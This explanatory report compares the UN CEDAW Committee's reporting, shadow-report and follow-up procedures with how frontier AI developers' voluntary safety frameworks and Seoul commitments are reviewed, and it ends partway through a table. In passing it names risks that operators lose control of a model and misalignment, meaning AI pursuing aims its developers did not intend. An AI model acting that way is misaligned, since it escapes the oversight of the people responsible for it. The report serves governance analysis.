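# CEDAW's reporting and shadow-report system as a model for checking AI developers' safety commitments

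## CEDAW monitoring and AI safety commitments: the background

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) is a United Nations treaty under which governments promise to end discrimination against women and to report regularly on their progress. The CEDAW Committee, a body of elected experts, reads those reports, questions the governments and publishes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) send the Committee their own accounts of a country's record, known as shadow reports.

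Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have published promises about how they will test and guard their most powerful models. They also write much of the public information about whether they have kept those promises. This arrangement resembles CEDAW's reporting system but has far fewer formal procedures. The CEDAW Committee has faced the same difficulty since 1982, because states report on their own compliance.

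### The treaty and the Committee

The UN General Assembly adopted CEDAW on 18 December 1979, and the treaty entered into force on 3 September 1981. Oxford International Organizations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention*, a legal commentary, gives both dates. By February 2026 the treaty had 189 states parties, which are states bound by it through ratification or accession, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Opens Ninety-Second Session*, a summary of the Committee's first meeting of the year.

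Connors explains in *Optional Protocol to the Convention*, a 2010 note for the UN, that these states agree to pursue a policy of eliminating discrimination "by all appropriate means and without delay". They must put in place a legal framework, with sanctions, that covers civil, cultural, economic, political and social rights. They must also try to change customs and attitudes that rest on the inferiority of either sex or on stereotyped roles. Anyone can look up whether a parliament has passed an equal-pay law, but it is much harder to judge whether attitudes have shifted, especially from a government's own account.

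The Committee has 23 members. States parties nominate and elect them from among their own nationals for four-year terms, but members serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. According to UN Geneva's summary of the February 2026 meeting, their chair, Nahla Haidar, pointed out that they are unpaid. The number 23 was a compromise. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group of the Whole* (1979), some delegations wanted 18 experts, like the committee for the UN's treaty on racial discrimination, and others wanted 23 to give smaller countries a better chance of a seat. Sweden proposed starting with 18 and moving to 23 as membership grew.

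### Why the drafters chose self-reporting

Before CEDAW, the UN relied on voluntary reporting, a history traced in *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020). In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked member states to report every three years on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no implementation provisions. Forty-one states, exactly half, replied in the first round, and 67 in the second. But the Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory look, and a later round went to a sub-commission that generally failed to read them. When the UN adopted a non-binding declaration on discrimination against women in 1967 and then invited voluntary reports on it, few states cooperated. By the mid-1970s the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN body of government representatives responsible for the subject, was drafting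 a binding treaty.

CEDAW's drafters could draw on the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. The drafters of that convention had debated three ways of holding states to their commitments: conciliation of disputes, complaints by individuals, and periodic reports by governments on themselves. They adopted all three, and several delegations described reporting as the bare minimum for a serious agreement. Of the three, CEDAW's drafters adopted only reporting. Creamer and Simmons credit Egypt, Nigeria and Zaire with the successful proposal, which copied the race convention's reporting clause almost word for word. It became Article 18, which requires a state to report within a year of joining, at least every four years after that, and whenever the Committee asks.

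The drafters left out the rest partly because of concerns about sovereignty. In 1979 the United States proposed a clause, also taken from the race convention, that would have let a state take a dispute over the treaty to the International Court of Justice. A number of delegations objected that CEDAW dealt with "internal rather than international affairs", according to the United Nations report of the drafting group. Others replied that many human rights treaties had such a clause, and that leaving it out would suggest that the world took women's rights less seriously. France brokered a compromise under which disputes would go first to arbitration and then to the Court. Only states can use this procedure, and any state can exempt itself when it joins the treaty.

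The other worry was that a stricter treaty would attract fewer members. Belgium made a late attempt to keep open the possibility of states and their citizens addressing the monitoring body directly, according to the United Nations record of the Commission's 1976 session. One objection was that the proposed article might deter many states from ratifying, and the Commission rejected it by 11 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. The General Assembly later considered allowing complaints by states and individuals but also decided against it, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on progress achieved* (1994), a draft history that the UN secretariat prepared for the Committee. No delegation seems to have proposed inspectors in the 1976 or 1979 debates on implementation, so the drafters never had to reject them.

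The main dispute was over who would read the reports. One side wanted the Commission on the Status of Women to do it, which would have meant government representatives reviewing governments. They argued that a new committee would cost too much and duplicate the Commission's work. The other side wanted a committee of independent experts and pointed out that the Commission's agenda was already full. Supporters of the expert committee won, and the monitoring article passed by 98 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions.

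In 1976, during the drafting of CEDAW, a group of NGOs asked for a paragraph allowing them to submit information on how states were observing the treaty. India made the related argument that women's organisations were well placed to report on "what is actually happening in the country", whereas a government might only recite its laws. Delegates drew up a compromise text that told states to use such organisations when preparing their own reports, but gave the organisations no direct way to report to the reviewers. They gained one later. *Shadow reporting & oral interventions*, a guide from the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific, dates the official inclusion of their views to 1997.

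An Optional Protocol, adopted in 1999, added some of what the drafters had refused. It lets individuals petition the Committee and lets the Committee inquire into grave or systematic violations. By February 2026 it had 116 parties, compared with 189 for the treaty. The protocol is twenty years younger, so the gap proves little by itself, but it fits the drafters' guess that states will accept a duty to report more readily than a complaints procedure.

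### How AI developers came to make safety commitments

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long office tasks. These companies' safety commitments mostly concern very large-scale harm rather than chatbots' everyday mistakes. The main fears are that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out serious cyberattacks itself, or that its operators could lose control of it. Some developers also watch for models that can automate AI research, because that could bring on the other dangers faster.

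In July 2023, the White House announced the first joint set of voluntary safety commitments by AI developers, made by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, to protect their models' learned parameters from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulation covered much the same ground.

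Individual companies then began to write safety frameworks, which are published policies on the severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The details differ, but the basic idea is that the developer picks a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a bioweapon, sets a threshold for it and tests new models against that threshold. The developer promises to have stronger safeguards in place before going further if a model crosses the threshold. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

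Governments and companies met at a summit in Seoul days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, with sixteen companies as the original signatories, and more had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to publish their own safety frameworks, as a few companies had already done by choice.

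The Seoul commitments are closer to the 1967 Declaration on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women than to CEDAW, the 1979 treaty that followed it. Both the commitments and the declaration state shared aims, and neither is legally binding. CEDAW added a legal duty to report and a permanent body to receive the reports, and the Seoul signatories have neither.

### Review and verification

Reviewing someone's conduct means judging it against a standard, using the reports and information that people submit. Verifying a commitment means establishing whether whoever made it has kept it, using evidence they do not control.

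Suppose a restaurant promises to keep its fridges below five degrees, and the owner writes down the temperature every morning. An official who reads the log in an office, compares it with last year's and asks why the Sundays are missing is reviewing the restaurant's compliance, while one who measures the temperature in the kitchen is verifying it. The first official can spot gaps, contradictions and suspiciously tidy figures, and she can ask better questions if a customer writes to her about getting food poisoning. But if the owner invents plausible numbers and nobody falls ill, she will probably never find out.

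The CEDAW Committee mostly reviews documents rather than inspecting conditions itself. It can still do better than a reviewer who sees only the government's own records, because an NGO that has run its own survey brings evidence the government does not control, and that may be enough to settle some points. The value of a check depends on where the evidence comes from, whatever the procedure is called. The same is true of AI safety commitments. Anyone with an internet connection can verify that a company published a framework by the promised date, but checking whether it ran the tests it describes on the model it released requires evidence from inside the company.

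Creamer and Simmons observe that when the stakes are high, treaties often supplement self-reporting with outside verification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states declare their stocks and report each year on destroying them, an international organisation checks the declarations through on-site inspections, and any party can request a challenge inspection of another party's facilities. This complicates the use of CEDAW as a template for AI, because bioweapons and major cyberattacks are much closer to the concerns of arms control than to those of a human rights committee. However, in one count that Creamer and Simmons cite, some 85 of 227 arms control agreements go no further than self-reporting.

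### Where the two systems match

The AI commitments have rough equivalents of the documents in CEDAW's system, but almost no equivalent of the people who are supposed to read them. The table below covers only voluntary commitments, not the duties imposed by laws such as the European Union's AI Act. A system card, in the second row, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

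| Part of CEDAW's system | Nearest counterpart in the voluntary AI commitments |
|---|---|
| One treaty, with the same duties for every party | Each developer's own safety framework, plus the common text from Seoul |
| State report, due at least every four years | System card, issued when a model comes out |
| The Committee | **Empty** |
| List of issues: the Committee's written questions before a review | **Empty** |
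| Shadow reports by NGOs | Scorecards and critiques by outside researchers and campaign groups |
| Constructive dialogue: the public questioning of a government delegation | **Empty** |
| Concluding observations: the Committee's published findings and recommendations | **Empty** |
| Follow-up reports on selected recommendations | **Empty** |
| Petitions and inquiries, for states that accept them | **Empty** |

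The third row is debatable, because government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do test some frontier models and have technical skills that no human rights committee needs. But they test by agreement with the developers, and their job does not include ruling on whether a company has kept its promises. The empty cells further down mostly follow from the lack of a standing reviewer. Nobody has the job of sending the questions or writing the findings, and an outside group that publishes a critique has no official reader to send it to.

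### Earlier proposals

A search of research preprints found no proposal to put AI developers through the kind of periodic review that human rights treaties use. The search did not cover law journals or policy institutes, where such a proposal is more likely to appear, so one may well exist.

The closest proposal found was *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which also borrows from human rights law but relies on adjudication, which CEDAW's drafters left out. It recommends a convention that would define the protected rights and set up a system of adjudication. National and international case law would then develop as judges responded to incidents or gave advisory opinions. The advantage is that a court can decide a case, while a reviewing committee can only make recommendations. But apart from giving advisory opinions, a court has to wait until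 something has gone wrong, which is a poor fit for risks that developers are supposed to prevent. Periodic review takes place whether or not there has been an incident, but delegates debating the race convention in 1965 noted that reports submitted every few years give nobody the chance to intervene while a violation is happening.

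## What is being checked: a shared treaty and self-written commitments

The CEDAW Committee judges every state party against one treaty, which no government can amend alone, while frontier developers can replace their own safety frameworks whenever they like. States can opt out of parts of CEDAW when they join, and some have opted out of a great deal, which narrows this difference.

### One treaty, with exceptions

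A state can join a treaty but formally decline some of its duties by entering a reservation. Under Article 28 of CEDAW, a reservation must not be incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". According to *Qualms about the CEDAW by the Muslim States* (2020), the International Court of Justice introduced that test in 1951, in a case about the Genocide Convention. CEDAW does not name anyone to apply the test, so each state decides for itself whether another's reservation goes too far. The convention on racial discrimination has a firmer rule, under which a reservation fails if two-thirds of the parties object to it.

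Some reservations are very wide. Article 2 contains the central duty to outlaw and eliminate discrimination, and Algeria accepted it only where it did not conflict with the Algerian Family Code, according to the United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW*. Much of the discrimination that CEDAW forbids takes place in family law, and Algeria's own legislature writes the code. A study for UNICEF found that a considerable number of reservations arguably "go to the heart of state accountability".

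Saudi Arabia went further when it joined in 2000. It declared that it had no obligation to observe any term of the treaty that contradicted Islamic law, and separately refused to give women equal rights over their children's nationality. Denmark objected that the reservations were "inadmissible and without effect under international law", in a text reproduced in *Saudi Arabia*, a collection of documents on the country's treaty record. Denmark still accepted the treaty as in force between the two countries "in its entirety", so in its view Saudi Arabia had taken on the duties it had tried to refuse. Sweden took the same position. Neither country could take the matter to the International Court of Justice, because Saudi Arabia had also opted out of the clause on disputes.

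The Committee addressed Saudi Arabia's general reservation in its 2008 concluding observations. It found the reservation so broad that it was contrary to the treaty's object and purpose, and urged the government to consider withdrawing it. The Committee also pointed out that the reservation was unnecessary if, as the Saudi delegation had assured it, Islamic law and the treaty did not conflict in substance. It had to raise the matter again in 2018. *Islamic Reservations to the Convention* (Pietropaoli, 2020) reaches the same legal conclusion about reservations that invoke Shari'a against CEDAW's central articles. Other treaty committees also ask states to withdraw reservations. The Human Rights Committee, for example, called one of Botswana's "vague and extremely wide", according to a United Nations compilation (2008).

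So the Committee can criticise a reservation but cannot remove it. A state normally has to declare its reservations when it joins, and afterwards it can narrow or withdraw them but not add new ones. This is useful because the exceptions are public and dated, and they should shrink over time.

### Who interprets vague duties

The duties in CEDAW are often vague, and the Committee clarifies them through general recommendations, which are published statements of how it reads the treaty. Article 21 gives it this power. The best-known example is General Recommendation 19 (1992), in which the Committee interpreted the treaty's definition of discrimination as including violence against women, which the treaty does not mention as such. States then had to expect questions about domestic violence, including whether they had done enough to prevent and punish abuse by private individuals. By the end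 of 2024 the Committee had issued 40 general recommendations.

General recommendations apply to every party to the treaty, but they are not binding in the way the treaty is, and a government can fairly complain that it never agreed to the interpretations in them. The people who write them are not under review. At Anthropic, by contrast, a member of the company's own staff makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

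### What the companies promised at Seoul

The closest thing AI developers have to a common text is the eight-clause set of commitments that the UK government published at the Seoul summit.

| Clause | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come |
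| III | To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard can bring the risk below that threshold |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this |
| VI | To keep to clauses I to V, and to assign staff, responsibilities and resources for it |
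| VII | To tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to its benefit, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

Clause IV is by far the strongest, but its force depends on the thresholds in clause II, which each company sets for itself. Clause VIII is weak because a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy it by saying so. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach, provided they publicly explained the change and their reasons. The definitions help a reviewer by including the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

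Governments could have supplied common thresholds, and 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies meanwhile wrote their own. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds. The frameworks also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind listed harmful manipulation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend), while Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

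### One threshold in three frameworks

Even when companies worry about the same danger, they define it differently. The table compares how three developers define the point at which a model gives relatively unskilled people dangerous help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025.

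| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed | "Uplift" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
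| What they could do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop, prepare or carry out an attack, including a radiological or nuclear one |
| Baseline for comparison | None given | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

Suppose a model raises a biology graduate's chance of making a known pathogen from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. A reviewer could argue that tripling the chance is significant help, which would cross Anthropic's threshold. She could also argue that the model has not crossed OpenAI's threshold, because it has not enabled someone who still fails 97 times out of 100. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, she would need to estimate how much harm the extra successes would do. The three companies could run the same experiment, get the same result and honestly announce different conclusions.

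### How developers revise their commitments

CEDAW's substantive duties have not changed since 1979. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached its ninth version in under three years, and five of the nine date from 2026.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed this language and separated the company's own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

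The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of the safeguards required at higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible" in a report.

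Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping a pledge, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, was more mixed. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to such risks would never get as much attention as a pause. But they also thought the old policy had given the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to commitments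 that the company would not follow in practice. This is a good reason to change the text, but accepting it means accepting much of what the critics say about the value of the original promise.

The change is also hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. On a strict reading, the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, whatever its rivals did. On a more lenient reading, signatories may change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length. The CEDAW Committee settled a similar question when it rejected Saudi Arabia's reservation, but nobody has the job of choosing between these readings of the Seoul commitments.

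Even after dropping the commitment, Anthropic voluntarily suspended general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until that happens, a reviewer can note the pause but has no rule for judging whether Anthropic ended it too early.

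### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause to the 2023 policy, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

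Anthropic previously started from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.4, it starts from a lower level and promises to go higher if rivals do. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

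OpenAI's clause still allows it to relax its safety requirements. The company announced in April 2025 that it might adjust them if a rival released high-risk AI (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These clauses resemble Algeria's reservation because the duty holds only while something outside the text permits it. They are harder to check, though, because a developer's safeguards are partly secret, whereas anyone can read the Algerian Family Code. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions apply.

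### Whether reviewing a rewritable text is empty

If a company can move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it, a finding that the model stayed below the threshold means very little. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online gives this objection some support:

- In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
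- In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state.
- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

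Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, some of them decent. For instance, it said that the three-month deadline had made teams test often rather than well. But even when a developer has a good reason to extend a deadline it has missed, we would still want someone else to approve the extension.

OpenAI's record raises the same suspicion. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unpersuasive. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about a model at the framework's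 highest level, "Critical". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after its Astra model came close to that level for cyberattacks.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out. It did not redefine the threshold to avoid this result. A company that can rewrite its own standard may still find it awkward to do so in public just when it applies.

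The better reply to the objection is that the changes can be reviewed. Every example in the list above comes from Anthropic's published record. Its policy requires the board to approve changes and the company to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The company also archives the old wording of its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). California law requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and to publish a justification when they make a material change.

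To judge a change, reviewers need to compare the old and new texts. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the old text, a model had to give expert-backed teams significant help with weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the new text, the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must also be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes it harder. A reader can see both effects by comparing the two versions, but not from Anthropic's one-line summary. The company has published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, so Williams and Freund had to work out those differences themselves.

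The threshold for automated AI research is the best test so far of whether such a text can still constrain a company. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, one way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one, so a measure of capabilities that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold.

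An outside reviewer, METR, then applied that wording. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report, whose figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold therefore still had meaning after three rewrites in six months.

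A reviewer could therefore judge each model against the framework in force when it was released, and judge each revision separately by its reasons and by whether it weakens the commitment. This works only if someone reads the right documents. Anthropic made its November declaration in an amended filing for its stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions of the filing and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

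## The reporting cycle, from self-report to follow-up

The CEDAW Committee and each government exchange documents in a fixed order, and each new round of questions starts from earlier criticism. The table shows the order under the simplified reporting procedure, in which the Committee sends its questions before the government writes its report. The UN publishes everything listed in the last column.

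| Step | Who acts, and on what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A working group of Committee members studies the state's record, including earlier concluding observations | A list of issues prior to reporting |
| Self-report | The government answers the questions | The state report |
| Hearing | The Committee questions a government delegation | A webcast and a written summary of the constructive dialogue |
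| Findings | The Committee weighs the report, the hearing and information from others, such as NGOs | Concluding observations |
| Follow-up | The government reports on a few selected recommendations within one or two years | A follow-up report |
| Grading | The Committee assesses the follow-up report | A letter with grades |

The Netherlands had its latest hearing in February 2026. The UN had planned the session for October 2025 but postponed it for lack of cash. The previous hearing was in November 2016, so the Dutch documents cover one full cycle.

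### The report and the questions

Under Article 18, a state must submit its first report within a year of joining. This report covers the laws, court practice and administrative measures that carry out the treaty. Later reports, due at least every four years, cover progress since then, according to CEDAW South Asia's *Review of Reports*, an NGO guide to the process. A state that has fallen behind can combine several reports into one.

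Under the traditional procedure, the government submits its report first, as the Netherlands did for its 2016 review. The CEDAW Committee read the Dutch report and responded with questions in March 2016 (*List of issues and questions in relation to the sixth periodic report*, 2016). In the first question, the Committee cited a paragraph of its previous concluding observations and asked what the government had done to bring the treaty into domestic law. The government answered the questions one by one in June (*Response of the Kingdom of the Netherlands to the List of issues*, 2016), and the hearing followed in November.

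The simplified procedure merges the state's report and its written answers into one document. The CEDAW Committee's *List of issues and questions prior to the submission* (2020), which Norway received in July 2020, opens with a reference to earlier criticism, so the government had to address that criticism at the start of its report. The Committee made this procedure the default in 2022, and 14 states have since opted out, according to UN Geneva. Nine of the ten lists awaiting adoption in February 2026 used the simplified procedure.

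The Netherlands used the simplified procedure for its latest review. Its *Seventh periodic report submitted by the Netherlands* (2022) is 29 pages of answers, some of which refer the reader to "the answer to question 6a". A government answering a set list of questions has less room to write about the subjects it prefers.

The disadvantage of the simplified procedure is that the Committee has to choose its questions before it sees the government's report. If the report has a gap or an odd figure, the Committee has to wait for the hearing to ask about it, whereas under the traditional procedure it can ask in writing beforehand. At a June 2026 meeting, the Committee's chair, Nahla Haidar, said the simplified procedure also creates much more work for the members and their UN staff (United Nations, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026).

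### The rule changes of February 2026

A pre-session working group of Committee members prepares the lists. Haidar said the group used to spend five days on this at every session. When the UN cancelled two of these meetings in 2025, the members met informally online in June and October instead. They still had to wait for the whole Committee to adopt their draft lists at a formal session.

In February 2026 the Committee revised its rules of procedure to allow itself to adopt lists of issues online, without confirming them at the next session. Panafrican News Agency (2026) reported that decisions prepared for the session also covered adopting follow-up assessments between sessions and, in exceptional cases, statements on controversial issues. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the Committee also revised its rules for individual complaints.

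Haidar still complained in June that unpaid members drafted the lists online and then had to wait for a formal session to adopt them. She may have been describing the old practice, or the new rule may not have changed it yet.

The new rules help with the paperwork but don't replace the hearing. Haidar said the Committee had held an online dialogue with only one country during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the UN cannot pay for sessions, the Committee can therefore still send questions and grade follow-up reports, but the backlog of hearings grows.

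### The public hearing

The Dutch hearing took place on 6 February 2026, according to *Emancipatiebeleid* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. The delegation represented the Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten, the four countries that make up the Kingdom of the Netherlands. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Commend* (2026) summarises what each side said.

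The Dutch delegation spoke first, and then Rick Lawson, who chairs the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gave the same audience a more critical account. He said that policymakers still did not know the treaty well 35 years after ratification, and that discrimination against pregnant women persisted. Daphna Hacker, the Committee member responsible for the Netherlands, opened the questioning, which ran to seven rounds on subjects from legal aid to divorce.

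The hearing brought out facts that were not in the 2022 report. The delegation said the government had cut the number of civil servants working on gender equality by 24 per cent. One expert asked why the Netherlands had ended its "feminist foreign policy", and the delegation blamed budget and staffing constraints. The Committee listed the change among its concerns later that month.

The format also makes it easy to avoid a question, because experts ask several before the delegation replies. One expert said that applying for Dutch citizenship was expensive and asked whether the government would lower the cost, but the summary records no answer. The summary is not an official record, so it may omit an answer that the delegation gave.

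The hearing also doesn't establish whether a number is right. An expert cited a 2020 study of women who had given birth in the previous four years, and said that three-quarters of them had faced discrimination over their pregnancy. IamExpat's *Many pregnant women still face discrimination in Dutch labour market* reports a figure of 43 per cent, from a 2020 study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights of 1,150 women who had had a child in the previous four years. The two figures may come from different studies or from different definitions of discrimination. According to the summary, nobody at the hearing raised the discrepancy.

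### The findings

The Committee sent its findings to the four governments on 23 February, 17 days after the hearing. The CEDAW Committee's *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report* (2026) begins with progress, such as a new law that defines rape by lack of consent, and then lists concerns by subject. Under most subjects, each concern has a matching lettered recommendation.

The roughly 80 recommendations vary a lot in how easy they are to check. The Committee told the government to remove fees for women's shelters and to amend the higher education law so that universities can favour women in selection where they are underrepresented. A reader will be able to see whether either has happened. It is much harder to tell when a government has complied with a recommendation to "strengthen measures to eliminate gender stereotypes".

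The Committee also records what is missing from the self-report. It regretted that the Dutch report did not cover Aruba or Sint Maarten and contained little about Curaçao. The head of the delegation, the Aruban minister Mervin Wyatt-Ras, had apologised at the hearing for Aruba's missing contribution.

The document ends with instructions for the next reporting round. In its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of the Netherlands* (2016), the CEDAW Committee had asked for the next report in November 2020, but this time it promised to set a date later.

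### Follow-up and its two grades

Governments report every four years, so the Committee picks a few recommendations on which each government must report sooner, within one or two years. NGOs can send in their own information by the same deadline. The Committee settled this method at its forty-fifth session, in 2010.

In 2016, the Committee chose four recommendations for the Netherlands and gave the government two years to report back on them. The Dutch government's *Information provided by the Netherlands in follow-up to the concluding observations* (2018) arrived on time, on 8 November 2018. The CEDAW Committee (2019) sent its grades five months later in a letter to the Dutch ambassador in Geneva. By contrast, the Committee took more than three and a half years to hold a hearing on the full report of 2022.

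Each recommendation gets one grade for what the government did and another for the quality of its information. The Dutch results were:

| Recommendation from 2016 | Action | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the Media Act so that gender stereotyping counts as discrimination | Not implemented | Satisfactory |
| Fund campaigns against stereotypes in the media, and study the link between sexist portrayals and violence | Partially implemented | Partially satisfactory |
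| Collect detailed data on violence against women | Partially implemented | Partially satisfactory |
| Investigate, prosecute and punish pregnancy-related discrimination | Partially implemented | Partially satisfactory |

The government got its best mark for information on the one recommendation it had not carried out at all. It had explained that freedom of expression applied in full to the media and that it preferred to encourage self-regulation. The Committee found this answer direct and thorough but still recorded that the government had taken no steps. A single combined grade would have hidden the difference between a government that openly declines to act and one that is vague about what it has done. A reviewer of AI developers would also want to grade information and action separately, since a company that admits to missing a commitment is more useful to the public than one that is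 evasive about it.

The grades have an obvious weakness, which is that the Committee's letter assesses what the government wrote and cites no independent evidence on whether it was true. The procedure also covers only a small share of the recommendations, since the four chosen in 2026 are about a twentieth of the total.

Many states are late even with this smaller task. Of the ten follow-up reports before the Committee in February 2026, four had arrived on time and the other six were one to six months late. The Committee was also about to send reminders to twelve more states, including China, France and Spain.

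### Pregnancy discrimination, from 2016 to 2026

The recommendation on pregnancy discrimination appears at every stage of the Dutch cycle. The dates given for the two Dutch reports are the dates the UN received them.

| Date | Source | What it contains on pregnancy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2016 | CEDAW Committee, concluding observations | A recommendation to do more to investigate, prosecute and punish reported cases |
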